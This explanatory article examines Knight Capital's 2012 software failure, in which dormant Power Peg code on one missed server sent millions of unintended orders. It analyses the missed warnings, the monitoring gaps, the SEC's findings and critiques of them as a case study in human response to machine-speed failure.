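# Knight Capital's 2012 loss as a test of human response to machine-speed failure

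## Knight's order router and the people who watched it

Knight Capital Group was an American trading firm based in Jersey City, New Jersey. It opened in 1995 and by 2012 was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software installation caused one of its automated systems to send millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff were at work at the time, so the case is evidence about how much people can do once a machine that acts many times a second goes wrong.

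The main official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

### A market maker for small investors

Knight's most profitable business was market making. A market maker posts a price at which it will buy a share (the bid) and a slightly higher price at which it will sell one (the offer), and earns the difference. It trades with its own money, so it bears the loss if the price falls before it can sell the shares it has bought. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* for 2011, the annual report that listed companies file with the SEC, reports pre-tax earnings of $256.1 million for this business. The whole firm earned $187.1 million, because other parts of it lost money. Automated quantitative models did the vast majority of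 the market making.

Most of the trades Knight carried out were for small investors. When a customer of Fidelity, TD Ameritrade or E*Trade placed an order, the broker could send it to Knight instead of the New York Stock Exchange. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* explains that Knight paid brokers for their customers' orders and guaranteed the customers a slightly better price than the exchange would give them. The quarterly figures in Knight's annual report add up to about $85 million of such payments in 2011.

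Six weeks before the failure, Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that Knight handled about 4 million trades on a typical day, worth over $24 billion a day in 2011, and measured its response times in milliseconds (Joyce, 2012, *Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*). He was defending his business against rules he disliked, but Knight's regulator, the SEC, also estimated that the firm was very large. It put Knight's share at roughly ten percent of all trading in listed US shares throughout 2011 and 2012, counting both its own trades and those it made for customers.

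### One order through SMARS

US shares trade on many competing exchanges and private venues at once, and each may have only a few hundred shares on offer at a given price. An order router is software that decides how to split an order and where to send the pieces. Knight's router, SMARS, accounted for about one percent or more of all trading in listed US shares, or roughly a tenth of Knight's total.

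When a customer wants to buy 500 shares, the order size Joyce used as an example in his testimony, the customer's broker sends the order to Knight. The order first passes through checks against mistaken orders in Knight's customer interface and its internal order management system. Knight can then sell the customer the shares from its own account, without sending an order to an outside market. If it needs shares from elsewhere, another part of its trading platform passes the order to SMARS.

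The whole order for 500 shares is the parent order. SMARS looks for available shares and sends out one or more smaller orders, called child orders, to fill it. Joyce's testimony includes an invented market that happens to have exactly 500 shares on offer, at four different prices. If SMARS bought all of them, the fills would come back like this:

| Child order | Shares bought | Price | Running total | Left to buy |
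|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | $10.01 | 100 | 400 |
| Second | 100 | $10.03 | 200 | 300 |
| Third | 200 | $10.05 | 400 | 100 |
| Fourth | 100 | $10.06 | 500 | 0 |

The customer would pay $10.04 a share on average. (Joyce's point in constructing the market was that Knight could often have supplied the shares itself at $10.01 or a little less.)

A router determines whether a parent order is complete by adding up the shares as executions come back. If the parent order is for Q shares and the child orders have bought E shares so far, Q − E shares remain, and the router should send another child order only while that number is above zero. The SEC describes such a count in Power Peg, an older function of SMARS that Knight stopped using in 2003. The software kept a cumulative total of executed shares and stopped routing child orders when the total reached the size of the parent order.

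An exchange cannot work out for the router whether a customer's order has been filled. It receives only the child orders, and a child order for 100 shares looks the same whether the customer still needs those shares or received them a minute ago. Stopping the stream of child orders therefore depends on information in the broker's own systems reaching the software that sends the orders.

### What the staff did instead of approving orders

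No one at Knight looked at the 500-share order before it went out, because there were too many trades for people to check each one. Four million trades, spread evenly over the six and a half hours of a regular US trading day, come to about 170 a second. If all 1,423 of Knight's full-time employees at the end of 2011 had spent the whole day approving trades, each would have had about eight seconds per trade.

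Eight seconds would also have been too slow to keep customers. By Joyce's figures, the average retail market order across the industry took nearly 12 seconds to execute in 2004 and less than one second in 2012. A firm that had a person check each order would have returned to the pace of 2004 or slower. Federal rules required trading venues to publish monthly statistics on execution quality, so brokers could compare Knight with its rivals, and Knight listed speed as one of the things it competed on.

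Knight kept human traders for a small part of the order flow. They handled oversized orders, unusual order types and shares that breaking news had unsettled. Machines handled all other transactions, while people set limits, watched positions and dealt with faults.

People at Knight set limits in advance, and some of these worked automatically. SMARS capped how far an order's price could be from the current market price at 9.5 percent, although the cap did not cover every kind of order. One trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Other limits depended on someone remembering and enforcing them. Knight's internal 33 Account temporarily held several kinds of position, including shares from executions that the firm's systems could not match to any unfilled customer order. Knight set a $2 million limit on the account's gross positions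 but did not connect the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure.

Knight's staff monitored its trading mainly through a screen called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades behind them had taken place. The firm told its shareholders that senior management and an independent risk control function monitored transactions in real time, together with position totals and profits and losses. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* for 2010 makes the same statement in the same words, so the arrangement was established before 2012. At the month-ends of 2011, Knight held an average of about $4.1 billion in shares and other instruments, counting both what it owned and what it had sold short (sold without owning). The two sides largely offset each other, leaving a net position of only $356 million. The people watching PMON were therefore used to seeing totals in the billions,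 and they had to judge whether the positions were in the right places and whether they were growing as somebody had intended.

Knight referred faults largely to its technology staff. An incident in October 2011 gives some idea of how the firm handled them. After a weekend disaster recovery test, one market-making desk mistakenly kept using the test data when trading opened on Monday, and its software generated automated quotes from it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after an execution, and added an item to a checklist. The SEC judged this repair too narrow because Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

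A human is in the loop when a machine cannot act without that person's approval, and on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can step in to stop it. Knight's staff were on the loop: nearly all of the firm's orders went to market without anyone's approval, and staff stepped in only afterwards, if at all.

A person on the loop must be able to see what the machine is doing and to stop it, but at Knight these abilities were separated. PMON was not connected to order entry, so a manager who saw an alarming position on it could not halt anything from that screen and would have needed other people to disconnect the system responsible. The SEC later wrote that Knight's technology personnel had needed clear guidance on when to do that, which suggests that they were the ones able to stop the system, while senior managers and risk staff had the best view of the positions.

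### Response time in four steps

For someone on the loop, what counts is how long the machine keeps going after it has gone wrong. That response time runs from the start of the fault to the moment it stops, and it has four parts:

- Detection lasts until someone at the firm notices that something is wrong.
- Attribution lasts until someone has worked out which system is causing the trouble. This is less than knowing why. An engineer can be certain that the router is sending the bad orders and have no idea which line of code is to blame.
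- Decision lasts until a person with the authority to do so resolves to stop the system.
- Action lasts until the stop takes effect and the unwanted orders cease.

Response time is the sum of the four stages, and a minute's delay costs the same in any of them. The stages do not always happen in order. If staff blame the wrong system, they may act quickly without fixing the fault, then have to return to attribution while it is still running.

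A firm can, in principle, act before it knows which system is at fault. It could use a kill switch, a control that cuts all its systems off from the market, at the first sign of trouble and find the cause later. But a false alarm would then interrupt the whole business. At Knight's ordinary pace, a ten-minute halt of the entire firm would have held up about 100,000 trades, many of them for customers of brokers who could send their orders to a competitor. Halting only SMARS would have affected perhaps a tenth of the business. A firm that fears interruption therefore has a reason to spend time identifying the faulty system so that it can halt only that one. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the fault costs in the meantime, which the people looking for it may not know.

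### What the law required by August 2012

The SEC had already decided that human monitoring was not enough. In November 2010 it unanimously adopted the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applied to every broker with direct access to an exchange (SEC, 2010). *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) required these brokers to establish, document and maintain a system of controls reasonably designed to limit the risks of that access. The controls had to prevent mistaken orders and orders that would take the broker or a customer past preset financial thresholds. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, they had to work automatically before an order reached the market, including when the broker was trading for itself. Brokers also had to review the controls regularly and have their chief executive certify them each year. All of these duties were in force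 by the end of November 2011, eight months before Knight's failure.

The rule put people in charge of designing and checking the automatic limits, and left software to block bad orders. It did not require a person to approve each order. In principle, a broker in Knight's position should therefore not have had to depend on someone noticing a number on a screen.

Knight did come to depend on that, which is why its 45 minutes test human response as well as software. Better alerts might have changed the outcome by letting staff detect the problem while a fix could still keep losses small. Or staff may have noticed soon enough but lost their time looking for the cause, in which case faster diagnosis would have prevented most of the loss. It is also possible that neither would have helped much given the role people had. In that case, the outcome depended on whether someone had the authority and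 the means to stop the router on suspicion, or perhaps the stop should not have waited for a person at all.

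## How one missed server led to four million trades

The unwanted orders on 1 August 2012 came from Power Peg, a function of SMARS that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Its code ran again because a technician installing new software missed one server. The SEC's order describes how this happened.

### An old function that could no longer stop

Knight left the retired code on the servers that handled live orders, where it could still run if called. The code's safeguard was a running total of executed shares, which made it stop once the parent order was full.

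In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier step in SMARS so that it could use it in another application, which disabled the counter for Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards, and nobody noticed the fault because no order had used the function for about two years. Power Peg could no longer stop once started, but nothing started it for the next seven years.

Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a Retail Liquidity Program, which was meant to get small investors slightly better prices. The SEC approved it on 3 July 2012 as a 12-month pilot, and the exchange planned to open it on 1 August. Knight had four weeks between approval and launch, though it may have begun work earlier. It wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part, and intended this code to replace Power Peg.

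The new software also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that determines which code handles it. In the old software, "yes" started Power Peg, while in the new software it sent the order to the Retail Liquidity Program code. SMARS ran on eight servers, and any server still running the old version would start Power Peg when it received an order with the flag set to "yes".

Knight began installing the new code on Friday, 27 July, and added a few servers on each of the following days. Firms stage installations this way so that a fault will show up on a few machines before it can affect all of them. The precaution probably had little chance to work here, because the exchange's program did not open until 1 August and few if any orders would have carried the flag before then. During the installation, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and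 no second technician checked the work. The group responsible for SMARS had no written procedures for deploying software, though other groups at Knight did.

*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a post on the finance blog jrvarma.in, ranks the untested change of 2005 first among these failures and the missing second check last. That ranking seems right judged by consequences. If the counter had still worked, the eighth server would have filled its orders by an outdated method and then stopped, and Knight might have had a few puzzled customers. A second check would still have been the easiest way to prevent the loss, because someone would only have had to compare eight machines.

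### A 1,000-share order on two servers

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. As before, Q is the size of the parent order and E is the number of shares bought so far.

On a server with the new code, E starts at zero and rises by 100 with each execution. After the tenth, Q − E is zero and the server stops.

On the eighth server, the flag starts Power Peg. It sends a child order for 100 shares, an exchange fills it, and the execution comes back to Knight. But the count no longer reaches the part of the code that sends the orders. The SEC describes the 2005 change only in outline. The simplest reading is that the counter now ran before any child orders had gone out, so E stayed at zero for Power Peg. On that reading, Q − E is still 1,000 after every execution, and Power Peg keeps sending child orders no matter how many shares it has bought.

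Another part of Knight's order handling system registered that the customer's order was complete, but it had no link to pass this information to SMARS. The customer received 1,000 shares, and all trades beyond that were Knight's own.

The totals for the morning, given below, work out at about seven executions a second for each affected parent order, with about 100 shares in each. At that average pace the two servers would compare as follows:

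| Time since the first child order | Shares bought, correct server | Executions, eighth server | Shares bought, eighth server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 seconds | 1,000 (stops) | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 70 | 7,000 |
| 1 minute | 1,000 | 420 | 42,000 |
| 45 minutes | 1,000 | 18,900 | 1,890,000 |

The two servers produce the same result for the first 1.4 seconds. The eleventh child order is the first sign of a fault, but by itself it looks normal, because it is for an ordinary number of shares in an ordinary stock. Only a comparison with the parent order would reveal that nobody wants it, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

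On a sell order, Power Peg likewise kept selling after it had sold all the customer's shares, which left Knight with a short position.

### 1,480 executions a second

The SEC found that 212 parent orders, all small and from retail customers, reached the defective code. SMARS turned them into more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, trading more than 397 million shares across 154 stocks.

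The faulty code turned 212 small parent orders into 4 million executions in 45 minutes, about as many trades as the whole firm handled on a typical day. It averaged about 1,480 executions a second and 18,900 per parent order.

When the trading stopped, Knight had net long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Together these positions came to $6.65 billion, well above the roughly $4.1 billion Knight held at an average month-end in 2011. But its overall net position was only about $350 million, almost exactly the usual figure, so anyone looking at that alone would have greatly underestimated the firm's exposure.

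In 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20 percent of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those 75, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. The most conspicuous case was Wizzard Software, a small company whose shares had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14, as Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. The price cap in SMARS did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened and intended them for the opening auction.

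The price moves also explain most of the loss. A firm that buys in such quantities drives up the price it pays, and the price falls back when it sells. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, reported that Knight apparently lost money because it had pushed up the value of many stocks and then had to sell them for less than it had paid. The reverse happened with the stocks it sold short. The final trading loss was about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion position. Knight's orders also meant that some other traders got worse prices that morning and some got better ones.

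### From a $440 million loss to a merger

Knight Capital (2012) announced on 2 August that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital (2012) put the cost at $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" matches this total, although its order describes the sum as a loss on the positions. For the trading alone, $457.6 million is the better number, and Knight Capital Group used it again in its 2012 annual report.

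Knight did not have that much cash. Knight Capital's *Form 10-Q* (2012) lists $364.8 million in cash and about $1.5 billion in shareholders' equity on 30 June, so the firm's assets still exceeded its debts after the loss. But a market maker has to finance large positions every day, and it depends on lenders and customers who can leave at short notice. Few of Knight's customers had any contractual obligation to send it orders, and some stopped. Knight's shares fell 32 percent on Wednesday 1 August and 63 percent on Thursday, a combined drop of about three quarters. By Sunday its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had revised its opinion on the 2011 accounts to warn of substantial doubt about Knight's ability to stay in business (Knight Capital's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data*).

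On Monday 6 August, a group of investors rescued Knight by paying $400 million for preferred shares, convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. The group included the brokers Jefferies and TD Ameritrade, the investment firm Blackstone and the trading firm GETCO. Full conversion would give the investors about 267 million shares, or 73 percent of the company, and leave the existing shareholders with 27 percent. Knight Capital (2012) told its shareholders that without the money, the loss of customers and lenders would have threatened its ability to operate.

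GETCO then bid for the rest of Knight. It beat a rival trading firm, Virtu Financial, and announced a merger with Knight on 19 December 2012, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital and Getco Complete Transformation to KCG*. The two companies completed the merger on 1 July 2013, eleven months after the failure, and became KCG Holdings (KCG, 2013). Virtu bought KCG for about $1.4 billion in July 2017 (Virtu Financial, 2017).

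### How far to trust the SEC's order

Nearly all the detail about the fault comes from a document the SEC wrote to settle its case against Knight. Knight paid a penalty but neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC had to show that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, so it had reason to dwell on the controls Knight lacked.

John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, objects to other engineers reading the order as an accident investigation. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, on his blog Kitchen Soap, he argues that it cannot serve as one because it measures Knight's conduct against a set of rules, which is a regulator's job. An investigation would have to explain why people's actions made sense to them at the time. A list of what they failed to do cannot explain that, because it describes events that never took place. In aviation, the National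 Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and a separate body regulates, whereas electronic trading in the United States had only the SEC.

The gaps Allspaw points to are real. The technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code, but the order gives no indication of whether that belief came from a deployment tool, a dashboard or memory. It also gives no reason why staff searching for the fault thought that removing the new software might help. Allspaw also notes that the order covers only failures, so readers can't learn from it what the responders did well. He complains that it gives no reason for moving the counter in 2005, but the SEC partly explains the move in a later paragraph, where it mentions the other application that needed the counter.

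Allspaw's criticism of the SEC's standards is less convincing. The rule required controls that were "reasonably designed", and he suspects that regulators judge this by results, so that Knight's controls would have counted as adequate on 31 July and inadequate the next day. But the SEC dated the violation from July 2011, more than a year before the failure. Parts of the rule were also quite specific. It required brokers to prevent orders that would exceed a preset capital limit, and Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that could block an order. A commenter on Allspaw's post, who signs as JC, similarly argues that the SEC had prescribed the relevant controls years in advance. Hindsight still played some part, since the SEC made its finding after the loss and this was its first case under the rule.

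The SEC's demand that SMARS have its own checks is also disputed. jrvarma.in compares it to asking every routine in a program to verify a customer's password again after the login page has done so. The comparison would hold if bad orders had entered SMARS from outside, but the 212 parent orders were valid and the earlier checks were right to let them through. The error arose inside the router, so only a check on its output or on the resulting positions could have caught it.

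An independent investigation would have had problems of its own. Richard Cook, who co-wrote *Behind Human Error*, replied to Allspaw that knowing the outcome biases people's judgement even after someone warns them of the bias, and that investigators tend to find the causes they already believe in. In his view, no account of the Knight failure can be neutral. That is a reason to ask which parts of the order depend on judgement.

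The mechanical details are the part of the SEC's account that depends least on judgement. Whether the eighth server had the new code, where the counter was and how many executions came back are matters of record, and neither the SEC nor Knight had an obvious motive to misstate them. Knight also said that newly installed trading software caused the erroneous orders, and its financial accounts support the size of the loss. No public source outside the SEC independently confirms the flag or the counter, but the explanation fits the totals well, because getting 18,900 executions from one small order would take something like an endless loop.

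Even on such matters there are loose ends:

- In the press release announcing the settlement, the SEC (2013) wrote that the router sent more than 4 million orders. Its order instead gives 4 million as the number of executions and says only that there were "millions" of child orders. The two need not be equal, because one order can fill in several pieces or not at all. The figure of 1,480 a second is therefore a rate of executions, and the rate of orders is unknown.
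- Knight's quarterly filing of August 2012 refers to an installation "that day", as quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012). The SEC has it starting on 27 July. The SEC's version is more detailed and came after an investigation, so it is probably the right one, and the last stage may have fallen on 1 August.
- The SEC writes that Knight received the 212 orders before the market opened. It also writes that further incoming orders activated Power Peg on the other seven servers after staff removed the new code from them. If those orders arrived during trading, either they are missing from the 212 or the description of the 212 is too simple.

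The third discrepancy leaves open how much of the damage came from the eighth server alone and how much from the attempted repair. The order is weakest on this kind of question. It gives clock times for the first warning e-mail and the market opening, but after that only a duration of about 45 minutes. It gives no time for the attempted repair or for when anyone first suspected SMARS, so any division of those 45 minutes into detection, attribution, decision and action has to be inferred from the sequence of events.

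## The warnings that reached Knight's staff

The first sign of the fault reached Knight at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the stock market opened. After trading began, more signs appeared on an internal risk screen and in messages from employees and the New York Stock Exchange. No public account describes any of these warnings as an instruction to stop the router.

### Ninety-seven e-mails before the open

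That morning Knight received customer orders that qualified for the new Retail Liquidity Program and were meant for trading before the regular session started at 9:30. According to the SEC, SMARS processed them, and an internal system began sending automated e-mails known as "BNET rejects". The e-mails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 the system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff, an average of one every 55 seconds.

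Knight had not designed this type of e-mail as an alert that required a particular person to act at once, and staff generally did not review such e-mails when they arrived. Nobody acted on these 97 before the market opened or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem, although they contained the name of the system at fault.

The wording "Power Peg disabled" probably didn't help, because Power Peg was long retired and any staff who recognised the name would have expected it to be disabled. To see a problem, a reader had to know that the new software should have replaced Power Peg's code, so that no live order could reach it. The engineers who prepared the installation presumably knew this, but the SEC does not say whether any of them were on the mailing list.

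Even someone who looked into the warnings might have found little wrong. The SEC reports no runaway trading before the open, and these early orders were separate from the 212 that later caused the losses. The word "reject" suggests that part of the system was refusing something, which can look like a working safeguard. Neither the router's name nor the error text indicated that the old code would start trading without limit at 9:30.

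*The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account based partly on second- or third-hand stories from former employees, does not mention the e-mails. It describes the period from 8:01 as going well, with the servers working as they had in tests. The account is weak evidence because it conflicts with the SEC's on basic facts, giving the number of servers as ten rather than eight. Still, its description of an uneventful morning is consistent with nobody having read the messages.

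### The 33 Account on the risk screen

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account on PMON, the firm's position-monitoring screen. The SEC gives no more exact time, but they evidently saw something unusual very early.

PMON generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, so someone had to be watching it to notice a problem. It also did not display the limits for accounts or trading groups, so a viewer had to know an account's limit to recognise that the account had exceeded it. If the unwanted positions had grown evenly to their final $6.65 billion, they would have reached about $150 million after one minute. That was less than 4 percent of the $4.1 billion that Knight held at an average month-end, and easy to overlook in a firm-wide total. But it was about 75 times the 33 Account's $2 million limit, which a person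 watching PMON would have had to remember.

The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. A late total will usually be too low while positions are growing, so staff may have seen figures that understated the problem. The SEC does not give the length of the delay, but if positions grew at the same even pace, a screen running two minutes behind would have left out about $300 million.

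Because the 33 Account also held other kinds of position, the SEC found, staff had no quick way to tell what the new ones were or where they came from. A router that keeps buying after an order is filled produces executions that match no open order. Had Knight kept the resulting positions in a separate account, a sudden rise there would have pointed towards its order-handling systems. *The Knight Capital Disaster* adds that the positions belonged to no trading strategy. If so, the strategies' own risk checks could not have detected them.

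Knight had reviewed its controls but missed these weaknesses. Before the Market Access Rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance department led an assessment that largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. PMON could pass such a test because it displayed positions, as it was designed to do. The SEC found that neither this assessment nor the later reviews adequately considered the risk of relying on a screen without automated alerts.

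### Messages and calls after 9:30

*Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that some Knight employees and New York Stock Exchange officials noticed a flood of erratic orders in the minutes after trading began. They sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers, according to the exchange and unnamed Knight employees. The article also reports that Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, told investors that the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. The exchange called at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

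Accounts differ on what the exchange told Knight. In the passage that Slashdot quotes, trading-floor officials called to try to find the cause of unusual swings in dozens of stocks, which suggests that they were asking a question. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group*, a business-school commentary, says Knight was warned that it was the source of the unusual trading. The commentary lists the same Journal article among its references, so it is probably not independent evidence. At most, the officials could have told Knight that the orders were coming from Knight. They could not see its internal systems, so they could not have told it to look at SMARS.

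Anyone with market data could see the disturbance by then. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume on the exchange that morning was 12 percent above the previous seven days' average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. Gogoi (2012), in *Glitch causes big swings in some stocks*, reported that the jump in Wizzard Software's price also came in the first minutes of trading. Many traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that Knight's employees could reasonably have missed the fault for the first minute or so, but that it was plain to everyone after that.

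Nobody at Knight is known to have noticed anything before the market opened at 9:30. Within about five minutes of the open, staff noticed a problem but did not know its cause. They had a growing position of unknown origin, strange prices in about 150 stocks and a call from an exchange. A faulty trading algorithm, bad data or a faulty router could have produced all of these. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, staff first suspected new and experimental algorithms. They also did not know how serious the situation was. The SEC writes that gaps in PMON and the 33 Account contributed to Knight's failure to promptly detect the "severity" of the problems.

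The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technological systems are prone to accidents because their parts interact in ways that are "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible". Min and Borch (2022) apply his theory to automated markets in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drawing on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm. After the market opened, Knight's staff faced a failure they could not immediately understand, as Perrow describes. His description does not fit the e-mails very well, because anyone on the list could have opened them and an engineer who knew the new software could probably have understood them.

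An alarm on the 33 Account could have brought detection forward by about five minutes at most, because people noticed the trouble within that time without one. But an effective warning before 9:30 could have prevented all 45 minutes of trading.

### Whether anyone could have used the e-mails

The SEC states in its order that a procedure for feeding the messages into Knight's monitoring "could have prevented" the event. It also calls the messages a "potential opportunity" to find and fix the fault before the market opened, though its press release omits the word "potential."

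To prevent the loss, someone would have had to read one of the 97 messages, realise that no order should be able to reach Power Peg, trace the error to the eighth server, and correct or disconnect that server by 9:30. Tracing and fixing the error looks feasible in 89 minutes, since it meant comparing the software on eight machines and copying across code that seven of them already had. Whether anyone would have read the message and understood it is less certain.

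An early warning could also have led staff to make the same mistake they made during trading, when they removed the new software from the seven good servers. If someone had connected the e-mails with the new software at 8:30 but had not found the missed server, going back to the previous version would have seemed cautious. All eight servers would then have started the trading day with the defective code, although staff would at least have had time to check their work without losing money. The evidence therefore supports the SEC's view that the warning could have helped, but doesn't show that it would have.

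John Allspaw, the engineer who objects to reading the SEC's order as an accident investigation, also disputes the weight it gives to the e-mails. On his blog, Kitchen Soap, he argues that people miss warning signs before every outage, and that nobody has found a reliable way to detect faults through automated messages. Engineers everywhere glance at alerts and take them for normal noise, because thresholds are never perfectly tuned. He asks whether the number 97 matters, and whether the SEC's paragraph would read differently had there been one message or 10,000. He also quotes the safety researcher David Woods, who warns that critical moments seem obvious only to people who know how events turned out.

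This is a convincing defence of the people on the mailing list. Leaving messages unread is sensible if they rarely require action, and the SEC's remark that staff generally did not review e-mails of this type suggests that Knight had been sending them for some time. But the SEC brought its case against the firm, claiming that it lacked a procedure. To rebut that claim, Allspaw would need to show that Knight could not have singled out these messages in advance.

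Knight knew that it had changed SMARS in the days before 1 August and that the program for which it had made the change began that day. It could have decided to watch for any unfamiliar error from SMARS that morning without knowing how the day would end. Industry experts told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that new trading software would normally put programmers and other employees on high alert, although the experts were speaking after the loss.

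How often the error had appeared before matters more than the number of messages. Allspaw asks whether Knight's systems had ever sent such e-mails before, and the SEC does not say. But the SEC attributes the 97 messages to the failed installation, and Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so the text "Power Peg disabled" was probably new that day even if other BNET rejects were routine. If it was new, a filter for errors that had never occurred before would have caught it regardless of how much other mail arrived. Allspaw's objection would be much stronger if the same text had arrived every morning for years.

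The objection that the e-mails seem important only in hindsight is also weaker after 9:30, because Knight's technology staff were by then looking for a cause. A search of the day's automated mail for errors would have turned up the name of the router, SMARS, 97 times. The search would not have shown them what to do about the router, but it would have given them a reason to examine it first.

### What the message lacked

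Allspaw lists further questions that he would put to Knight's staff in a debriefing. He would ask why the messages went by e-mail, whether the recipients trusted them, and whether they contained enough context for an engineer to act. Together with the SEC's findings about PMON, his questions suggest four things that the same message would have needed to work as an alert:

| Requirement | The e-mail of 1 August | A possible alert |
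|---|---|---|
| An owner | Sent to a group, with no known duty to respond | Goes to the engineer responsible for SMARS that morning, then to a deputy if there is no reply |
| A channel that interrupts | E-mail that staff generally did not review | A page or telephone call that repeats until someone acknowledges it |
| A stated consequence | "Power Peg disabled" | "Customer orders are reaching code that we have retired" |
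| An action | None that the SEC mentions | "Disconnect this server before 9:30 and compare its software with the others" |

The consequence would have been the hardest part of the warning to write. Nobody at Knight had realised that Power Peg's share counter no longer worked, so nobody could have predicted an endless stream of orders in a warning. A designer could have known only that live orders should never reach retired code. That was reason enough to act before the open, because disconnecting one server would have done little harm. The other seven could probably have taken over its orders, each doing about 14 percent more work.

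If a telephone had rung for each of the 97 errors, it would have rung every 55 seconds, and its owner would soon have silenced it. A system that interrupted staff would therefore have had to combine the errors into one alert with a running count. Knight would also have had to exclude most routine rejects from these alerts, since people tend to stop responding to alarms that usually mean nothing.

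An alarm on the 33 Account would have been simpler to build. Howard Tai, a specialist in high-speed trading at the research firm Aite Group, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that every firm he had worked for built several warning signals into each of its trading systems. Knight had already set a limit for the account, so the software needed only to compare the position with that limit and alert someone. But the alert would have come after the market opened, when senior staff could already see the position on their screens.

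## The search for the fault and what each minute cost

Knight's staff knew within about five minutes of the opening that something was wrong, but the router kept trading for more than half an hour, probably about 45 minutes. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market, and one of their attempted repairs made the problem worse.

### Traced to Knight within minutes

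People outside Knight saw the disturbance as soon as it began. The market-data firm Nanex reported that its monitoring alarms went off for hundreds of stock symbols from 9:30, and that several stocks sustained more than 100 trades a second. New York Stock Exchange officials contacted the SEC, where an official in the market watch room sent regular alerts to senior staff. According to *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012), a news article reproduced on a blog without a byline, the authorities traced the problem to Knight within minutes. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that many people on the exchange floor also knew where the trades were coming from. Exchange officials went to Knight's booth on the floor and questioned its traders.

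The exchange first called Knight at about 9:35. In a Wall Street Journal passage that Slashdot quotes, people familiar with the morning's events say that Knight's traders and their supervisors had difficulty locating the problem in the firm's systems. They also say that the exchange had to call several times before it decided to shut the firm off, but they give no times for the later calls.

The exchange had few rules that fitted the situation. *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* explains that most measures against erratic trading responded to large price swings, while Knight's orders at first stood out for their volume. The circuit breakers that halt trading in a single stock did not operate until 9:45, 15 minutes into the trading day. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported that trading paused in only five of the 154 stocks in which Knight had unwanted trades. One was Molycorp,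 a mining company. More than 5.7 million of its shares changed hands in the first 45 minutes, over twice the usual number for a whole day, at prices between $14.35 and $17.50.

The exchange could cut off the orders as long as it knew they came from Knight, even if it didn't know which of the firm's programs had produced them. Knight's staff wanted to find the faulty system because they hoped to repair it and keep the rest of the business running.

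### Eight sets of software

Two people briefed on the matter told Bloomberg News that Knight's staff looked through eight sets of software before they worked out what had happened. If these were eight separate trading systems, staff were very slow to identify the one at fault. A search spread evenly over the 40 minutes between the exchange's first call and 10:15 would have taken five minutes per system.

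But SMARS ran on eight servers, and the two people may have been describing those. In that case, Knight had already narrowed the search to the router and was looking for the fault inside it. The matching number makes this plausible, but it could be a coincidence. The two people also said that the old software multiplied trades by one thousand, while the SEC's totals work out to about 18,900 executions per parent order, so they were not precise about everything.

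The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to serious incidents and no procedure for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally. Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the problem while trading continued. An engineer who disconnected SMARS would have interrupted customers' orders and might have had to defend that choice if the fault turned out to be elsewhere. Without a rule for when to stop searching and disconnect, it was easier to keep searching, which required no such defence but cost Knight far more.

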